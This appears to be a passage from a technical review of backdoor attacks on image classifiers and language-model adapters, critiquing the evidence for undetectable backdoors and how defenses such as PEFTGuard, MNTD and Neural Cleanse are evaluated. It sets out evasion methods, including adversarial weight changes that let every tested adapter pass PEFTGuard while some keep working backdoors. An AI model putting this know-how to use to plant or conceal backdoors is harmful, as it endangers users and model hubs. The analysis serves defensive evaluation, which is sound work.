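The backdoor made a large difference in some cases and almost none in others, where the trigger already fooled the clean model. The comparison may overstate the backdoor's effect, because the researchers optimized each trigger on the backdoored model. Accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points on ResNet18 and by at most three on the Vision Transformer.

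Eggen and colleagues tested seven defenses. Five alter the model by pruning it, fine-tuning it, doing both, limiting the size of its weights, or adding noise to them. The other two, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse did not reliably identify the target class in any of the 16 cases, and SmoothInv also found effective triggers for classes the attacker had not targeted.

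The researchers conclude that no defense neutralized the backdoor without making the model unusable, but some of their results suggest otherwise. On one pair of blood cell classes, limiting the size of the weights cut the trigger's success rate from 90% to 54%, close to the clean model's 49%, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. On a pair of tissue classes, it cut the success rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% for the clean model, and accuracy fell by three points.

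They did not run a spectral test on the weights or report the original weights' variance σ². That variance is needed to compare the spike with the random-matrix limit, which is θ/σ² = 1 for their layer. The last column of the next table assumes that σ² is 1/512, a plausible scale for a layer with 512 inputs. The other figures are for the basophil attack on ResNet18.

| Spike θ | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | θ/σ² if σ² = 1/512 |
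|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9% | 98.2% | 5 |
| 0.025 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 98.2% | 51 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 92.3% | 256 |
| 1 | 100% | 80.7% | 512 |

On this assumption, every setting is above the limit, including one that barely improves on the clean model's 19%. Random noise would therefore not hide the spike, though the backdoor could still be hard to identify among a trained layer's other strong directions. In the table, making the backdoor stealthier by reducing the spike from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the success rate by only nine percentage points.

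Eggen and colleagues call undetectability a conjecture for two reasons. First, nobody has a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, so there is no clean distribution to use in a proof. Second, the secret direction is no longer random. Sparse PCA is hard because the direction is unknown, but here a defender could get candidate directions by training the same kind of logistic regression on each pair of classes, and ten classes have only 45 pairs.

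The conjecture therefore depends on the defender not knowing what clean weights look like. Eggen and colleagues assume a customer who cannot train clean models for comparison, but a public hub with many similar models might be better able to make that comparison. They also analyze the added layer before it is merged into the output layer. The customer receives only the merged layer, which has just one row of weights per class, and they do not analyze how hard it would be to detect the backdoor there.

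### Masking the backdoor with noise

Choudhary and colleagues avoid the problem of the unknown clean distribution by creating one. They start with a trained image classifier and change some of the weight vectors in its final layers. Each altered vector becomes

w + η + ξs,

where w is the original vector, η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every direction, s is a secret sparse direction, and ξ is a random number with variance σ². The clean model used for comparison contains w + η, with the noise but without the backdoor. After the defender subtracts w and divides by τ, the two cases differ only by a spike of size θ = σ²/τ² along s. This is exactly the sparse PCA problem, so the proof no longer requires the original weights to be random.

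Eggen and colleagues object that the comparison model is itself altered and does not resemble a normally trained model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the noise is weak enough that it rarely changes a prediction, so the noisy model has no backdoor and a sound detector must not flag it. In their tests, the noisy and original models agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of images.

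The reply works if the defender only wants to know whether the model contains a backdoor. But a hub that has the original weights could reasonably reject any model with unexplained noise in its last layers, whether or not it has a backdoor. The proof does not show that the backdoored model is hard to distinguish from the original.

A more serious problem is the strength of the spike, θ, which the theorem requires to be much smaller than k√(ln d / n). Here k is the number of nonzero coordinates in s, d is the length of each weight vector, and n is the number of altered vectors. The table compares this bound with the values that Choudhary and colleagues' reported settings imply.

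| Network | Spike θ in the experiments | Theorem's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 4,100 to 16,400 | 15 |
| ResNet-18 | 9,200 to 25,600 | 17 |
| Vision Transformer | 6,400 to 12,500 | 15 |

The spikes are hundreds of times too strong. The researchers argue that θ does not grow faster than k from one network to the next, which they consider compatible with the theorem. But the theorem only applies in the limit of very large networks, and three networks are too few to establish such a trend. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor would go undetected at the sizes they tested.

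A simple spectral test would probably detect the backdoor in ResNet-18, where the attack alters ten weight vectors of length 512. If the defender subtracts the original weights, the largest singular value is about 26τ for noise alone, but would typically be about 300τ with even the weakest spike. The proof is supposed to cover a defender who knows the original weights.

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors that reconstruct triggers, but no spectral test. They used ten backdoored and ten noisy clean models for each of nine combinations of network and data set. The average advantage was 0.12. They counted a difference in either direction as an advantage, so even random guessing would score above zero. One detector flagged either all or none of the models in most cases, so its results are weak evidence about stealth. Another detected 90% of the backdoored models in one case, but also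 flagged 40% of the clean ones.

The attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, but its average success rate on the other two data sets ranged from 61% to 96%. Accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points. Three detectors mostly missed the attack in these experiments, but the theorem describes a much weaker spike, which nobody has shown to work in these networks.

Another approach uses cryptographic obfuscation, which makes a program's inner workings unreadable. In theory, this can hide a backdoor in any neural network, but Choudhary and colleagues consider it still impractical.

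### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to disable even an undetectable backdoor by treating every model as if it had one. Fine-tuning is the simplest method, but it is unreliable. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on a few hundred clean images, the attack success rate on photographed house numbers fell from 80% to 3% for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it stayed above 99% for two of the three networks.

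Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the defender add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's outputs. Two inputs that are close together are then guaranteed to receive nearly the same output, whatever the attacker did to the weights. This disables any trigger that is small compared with the noise. Adding more noise disables larger triggers but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

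A customer who outsources only the computation can also supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the provider used them. That would block the white-box constructions described above. It would not help a customer who relies on the provider to design the training procedure, and such proofs take much more computation than the training itself.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the defender uses known structure in the correct answers. The techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for any one input can be calculated from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f, so that

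f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r. A model gives the right answer for 99% of random inputs but the attacker's answer for a triggered input x. The defender picks a random r and asks the model about x + r and r instead. In a suitable finite number system, each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so the model never sees the trigger. The chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating this three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error to about 0.1%.

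This kind of defense needs only the model's outputs, and it works equally well whether the backdoor is spread over many directions, hidden in one sparse direction or protected by cryptography. But it depends on the task, and Goldwasser and colleagues claim only that removal is sometimes possible, when the correct labels have suitable properties. No known formula can calculate from the labels of random images whether a photograph shows a stop sign, so the example above does not apply to most of the models in which researchers have planted backdoors.

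## What counts as a defense-aware evaluation

A high detection rate is evidence of a durable defense only if the attacker was trying to evade it and had a fair chance of succeeding. A convincing test has five features:

1. The attacker targets the quantity that the defense measures.
2. The researchers report attack success and clean accuracy for the same models that evade detection.
3. They fix the false positive rate before the test.
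4. The defender can retrain on examples of the attack.
5. The researchers state what the attacker knew and how much data and computing the attack took.

The first feature matters because a standard attack is rarely the right one, as Tramèr and colleagues found with defenses against adversarial examples.

### Unseen attacks and adaptive attacks

Researchers often test a detector on attacks that were not in its training data. This measures how well the detector generalizes, but the people who designed those attacks were not trying to evade it. Suppose a detector flags any adapter with a spectral concentration above 0.12, and it catches four unfamiliar attacks with concentrations of 0.14, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20. An attacker who knows the cutoff would aim for 0.11, and the four detections don't show whether a backdoor could still work at that level.

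An attack designed to be stealthy is not necessarily adaptive either. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tests a simple classifier of model weights on networks from a 2022 competition, whose backdoors (also called trojans) were meant to be hard to detect. The backdoors' designers had other detectors in mind, so the backdoors are unseen attacks for this classifier.

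A defense can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, call such failures non-robust cases. These come from the task, the network or the training settings, not from an attacker's knowledge of the defense. The researchers found two such cases for each of three well-known detectors, using only small, fixed triggers of the kind the detectors were built to find.

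One case needs no experiment. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest trigger for each class and flags the model if one trigger is unusually small. It measures this with an anomaly index,

(median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size),

and flags the model if the index is above 2. When there are only two classes, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it. The index is then always 1/1.4826 = 0.67, even if one trigger has size 10 and the other 1,000. Neural Cleanse can therefore never flag a two-class model.

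The two kinds of failure are not always easy to tell apart. Another detector, ABS, assumes that one neuron or a small group carries the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned clean networks on poisoned data while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value, which they argue forces the backdoor to spread across many neurons. The backdoors succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. On one network, ABS scored the backdoored version 0.218 and the clean version 0.212, when a score of 0.88 would have triggered an alarm. The researchers count this as a non-robust case, but they chose the method because it violates ABS's assumption, so it looks like an adaptive attack by Athalye and colleagues' definition. ABS also missed ordinary backdoors that succeeded over 99% of the time when 11% of the training data was poisoned.

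An attacker who learns where a detector fails can exploit that failure. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA adapters, its AUROC was 0.000, meaning it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Z-PEFT had a similar problem with the same adapters. But the AdaLoRA backdoors in this collection worked only 11% of the time on average, so they are a poor test of whether an attacker could use AdaLoRA to hide a reliable backdoor from either detector.

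### Fixing the cutoff in advance

A high AUROC is of little use without a workable cutoff. MNTD, the third detector Qiu and colleagues examined, learns to recognize backdoors from the outputs of several thousand small models. Its published code set the cutoff at the median score of the test models, which a real defender would not know. When Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the training models instead, accuracy was about 50% for all ten classifiers they trained, no better than guessing. In one case the training median was −4.69 and the test median was 15.70, so the detector flagged almost every test model, clean or not.

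MNTD's scores also depended on how long the models had trained. On a larger network, its AUROC was 0.43 when clean and backdoored models trained for the same length of time, and 0.13 when the clean ones trained for twice as long.

PEFTGuard had a milder version of the cutoff problem. After training on one attack, it ranked adapters from a second attack well, with an AUROC of 0.965, but classified only 64% of them correctly because its cutoff was in the wrong place. Training on three attacks and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on a fourth, unseen attack to 90–95%.

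Researchers can hide this problem by choosing the cutoff after the fact. Pitzalis and colleagues calculate Z-PEFT's accuracy by flagging exactly as many adapters as they know to be backdoored. They acknowledge that this measures how well the scores separate clean adapters from backdoored ones, not how the detector would perform in use. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fix their cutoff before the final test, placing it a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score in a validation set. But this cutoff is not set to achieve a particular false positive rate, and choosing it requires examples of the backdoors that the defender wants to catch.

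A low false positive rate also takes many clean models to establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models, its true rate could still be as high as the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

at the usual 95% confidence level. Setting n to 50 gives the 6% limit for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean adapters without a single false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

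### Attacking PEFTGuard

Sun and colleagues ran one of the few adaptive tests of a detector that examines adapter weights. They first built PADBench, the library of 13,300 adapters (5,900 clean and 7,400 backdoored) that Pitzalis and colleagues later used. It covers nine base models, LoRA and four of its variants, and ranks from 8 to 2048. Every backdoored adapter was trained on data that was 5% poisoned. The detector, PEFTGuard, is a neural network that reads the full weight changes, which for a 7-billion-parameter model are about a billion numbers per adapter. In most settings it classified at least 98% of new adapters correctly when trained on the same kind of attack.

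The adaptive attacker in the PEFTGuard test starts with a finished backdoored adapter and alters its weights to make it look clean. The simplest method adds random noise. The other four come from research on adversarial examples. For these, the attacker trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same adapters with the same settings, uses the copy to find changes that lower the score, and then tries the altered adapter on the original detector. FGSM takes one large step, I-FGSM and PGD take many small ones, and C&W balances the size of the change against its effect on the detector.

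The table shows results for adapters that classify film reviews.

| Change to the adapter | Evaded PEFTGuard | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Random noise, strongest | 0% | 64.6% | 79.3% |
| FGSM, small | 14% | 90.8% | 84.3% |
| FGSM, large | 92% | 44.9% | 13.9% |
| I-FGSM, small | 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| I-FGSM, medium | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
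| I-FGSM, large | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| PGD, small | 21% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| PGD, medium | 65% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| PGD, large | 100% | 83.4% | 40.8% |
| C&W, lowest evasion | 34% | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| C&W, highest evasion | 87% | 97.0% | 57.0% |

When every adapter evaded PEFTGuard using I-FGSM, clean accuracy hardly changed and the backdoor lost only some of its reliability. Sun and colleagues conclude that PEFTGuard is robust because evading it badly damages the adapter, but that is true of FGSM and not of the better attacks.

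The averages may also overstate that loss for the attacker. With the medium I-FGSM change, 35% of the adapters did not evade the detector. Even if all of those had backdoors that always worked, the other 65% would need an average success rate of (79.1 − 35)/0.65 = 68% to produce the overall average of 79.1%.

After the large I-FGSM change, the success rate averaged 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 48.1 percentage points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is √(0.455 × 0.545), or 49.8 points, and it occurs only when every value is 0% or 100%. If the reported spread is across adapters, as it seems to be, most of them must have either kept a nearly perfect backdoor or lost it almost completely. Somewhat under half would then have kept it, and all of them evaded PEFTGuard. An attacker could alter several adapters, test each one and publish one that still worked.

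This attacker was well informed but did not use an especially strong attack. Sun and colleagues describe changes that lower the detector's score, but they do not describe further training to preserve the backdoor at the same time. An attacker who pursued both goals would probably do better. The defense was also limited, because PEFTGuard was not retrained on the altered adapters. The researchers give no false positive rate for the test, so a stricter cutoff might have caught more adapters.

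PEFTGuard does not calculate singular values, so its weakness may not carry over to detectors that do. Many tiny changes to a billion inputs can add up to a large change in PEFTGuard's score. A classifier with only 20 inputs gives an attacker fewer ways to do this, but also fewer numbers to bring into the normal range.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a 2022 competition for both attackers and defenders, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). Attackers had to train 200 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each with a specified backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time. They were given clean networks to imitate.

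The organizers used their own evasive backdoors as a baseline. They fine-tuned clean networks to add a backdoor while keeping the resulting networks similar to clean ones. They also trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, which makes it harder for a detector to find a working trigger by chance.

The organizers' server scored each entry with three detectors. One was MNTD, retrained each time on the submitted networks. The other two were fixed and relied on a network's accuracy and on how specifically it responded to its trigger. An entry's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, which attackers tried to minimize.

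In the last round, defenders received networks made with one of the three best attacks and could develop new detectors.

| Backdoors | Detectors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best of the server's three | 0.94 |
| Organizers' evasive baseline | Best of the server's three | 0.74 |
| Three best entries | Best of the server's three | 0.49 to 0.54 |
| Made with one of those three methods | Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS | 0.49 to 0.60 |
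| Made with the same method | Three best new detectors | 0.997 to 1.00 |

The scoring slightly overstated the attackers' success because it rewarded them for pushing the AUROCs of the two fixed detectors below 0.5, where a defender could improve detection by reversing the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues report that the best entries still beat the evasive baseline after accounting for this. MNTD, by contrast, fell to chance, even though it could train on the backdoors it was trying to detect. Letting a defender retrain is therefore not enough if the detector examines properties that don't reveal the backdoor.

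The new detectors relied on different evidence, and one of the two that reached a perfect score applied a neural network directly to the weights. The team with the third-best score had also won an earlier round, on larger and more varied networks, by fitting simple models to summary statistics of each layer's weights. The organizers see this as good news for defenders because it suggests that a backdoor is hard to insert without leaving a trace in the weights.

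That conclusion needs some caution because the server had never scored the attackers on their weights, so they had little reason to hide that mark, and the competition ended before they could respond. The winning attack was adaptive against the server's detectors but not the new ones. The new detectors presumably also learned from labeled examples of the attack, which a hub would not have for a new attack. All the networks in the last round were tiny by current standards.

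Whichever side moves last has an advantage, so the result of a single round is weak evidence about the next. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) models a longer contest in which the attacker retrains the backdoored network and the defender retrains the detector in response. The attacker still wins, but these detectors examine a network's outputs, and the result may not hold for detectors that examine weights.

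On a public hub, attackers can keep adapting to the current detector, but the hub can rescan old uploads whenever a better detector appears. Rescanning does not help people who have already used a compromised adapter, but it limits how long an evasion remains useful.

### Accounting for effort

An evaluation can also mislead if one side puts in much more effort than the other. PADBench lets an attacker copy PEFTGuard without training any adapters. An attacker without it would not need to train many, since PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy after training on 100 adapters. A detector with secret training data might be harder to copy, but only until somebody built a similar collection.

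How much training the defense receives also matters. Pitzalis and colleagues limited PEFTGuard to 24 hours of training, enough for almost three passes through the data. Its AUROC averaged 0.84 on four unseen attacks, while Sun and colleagues' best version scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the same attacks. The comparison fairly represents a defender with little computing power, but it understates what PEFTGuard can do.

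An existing kind of experiment could test Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' conjecture about stealth. The attacker would train adapters to keep the backdoor working while lowering the detector's score, giving the score more weight in each successive batch. For each batch, the researchers would report the share of adapters that evade detection at a 1% false positive rate, along with the attack success rate and clean accuracy of those that do. They would then repeat the test after training the detector on some of those adapters. If the backdoors failed before the adapters became hard to detect, the conjecture would hold for that attack.

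### The strongest attacker each defense has faced

The table lists the most demanding test described for each main defense. Defenses that examine the spectrum of a weight change have had the least adaptive testing.

| Defense | Strongest attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Controls training and makes triggered and clean representations alike | Backdoor still worked 97.3% of the time |
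| SPECTRE | Poisons data so that triggered and clean representations overlap | Found none of the poisoned images in one attack, and the backdoor still worked 94.8% of the time |
| BARBIE | Changes the distances between representations, but does not target BARBIE's score | Detected at least 99.7% of models |
| CLP | Controls training and weakens the neurons that CLP would prune (Grond) | Backdoor still worked 87.9% of the time |
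| WeightWatch | No adaptive attacker, though its designers describe an evasion that reorders the model's hidden dimensions | Evasion not measured |
| Logistic regression on 20 weight statistics | Unaware of the detector, with the same kinds of trigger as in calibration | No errors on 300 adapters |
| Z-PEFT | Unaware of the detector, with attacks missing from its training data | Average AUROC of 0.94 after training on several other attacks |
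| PEFTGuard | Alters the adapter using a copy of the detector | All adapters evaded detection at 96.9% clean accuracy, and their backdoors worked 45.5% of the time on average |
| New detectors in the Trojan Detection Challenge | Adapted to earlier detectors, but not to these | AUROC of 0.997 to 1.00 |
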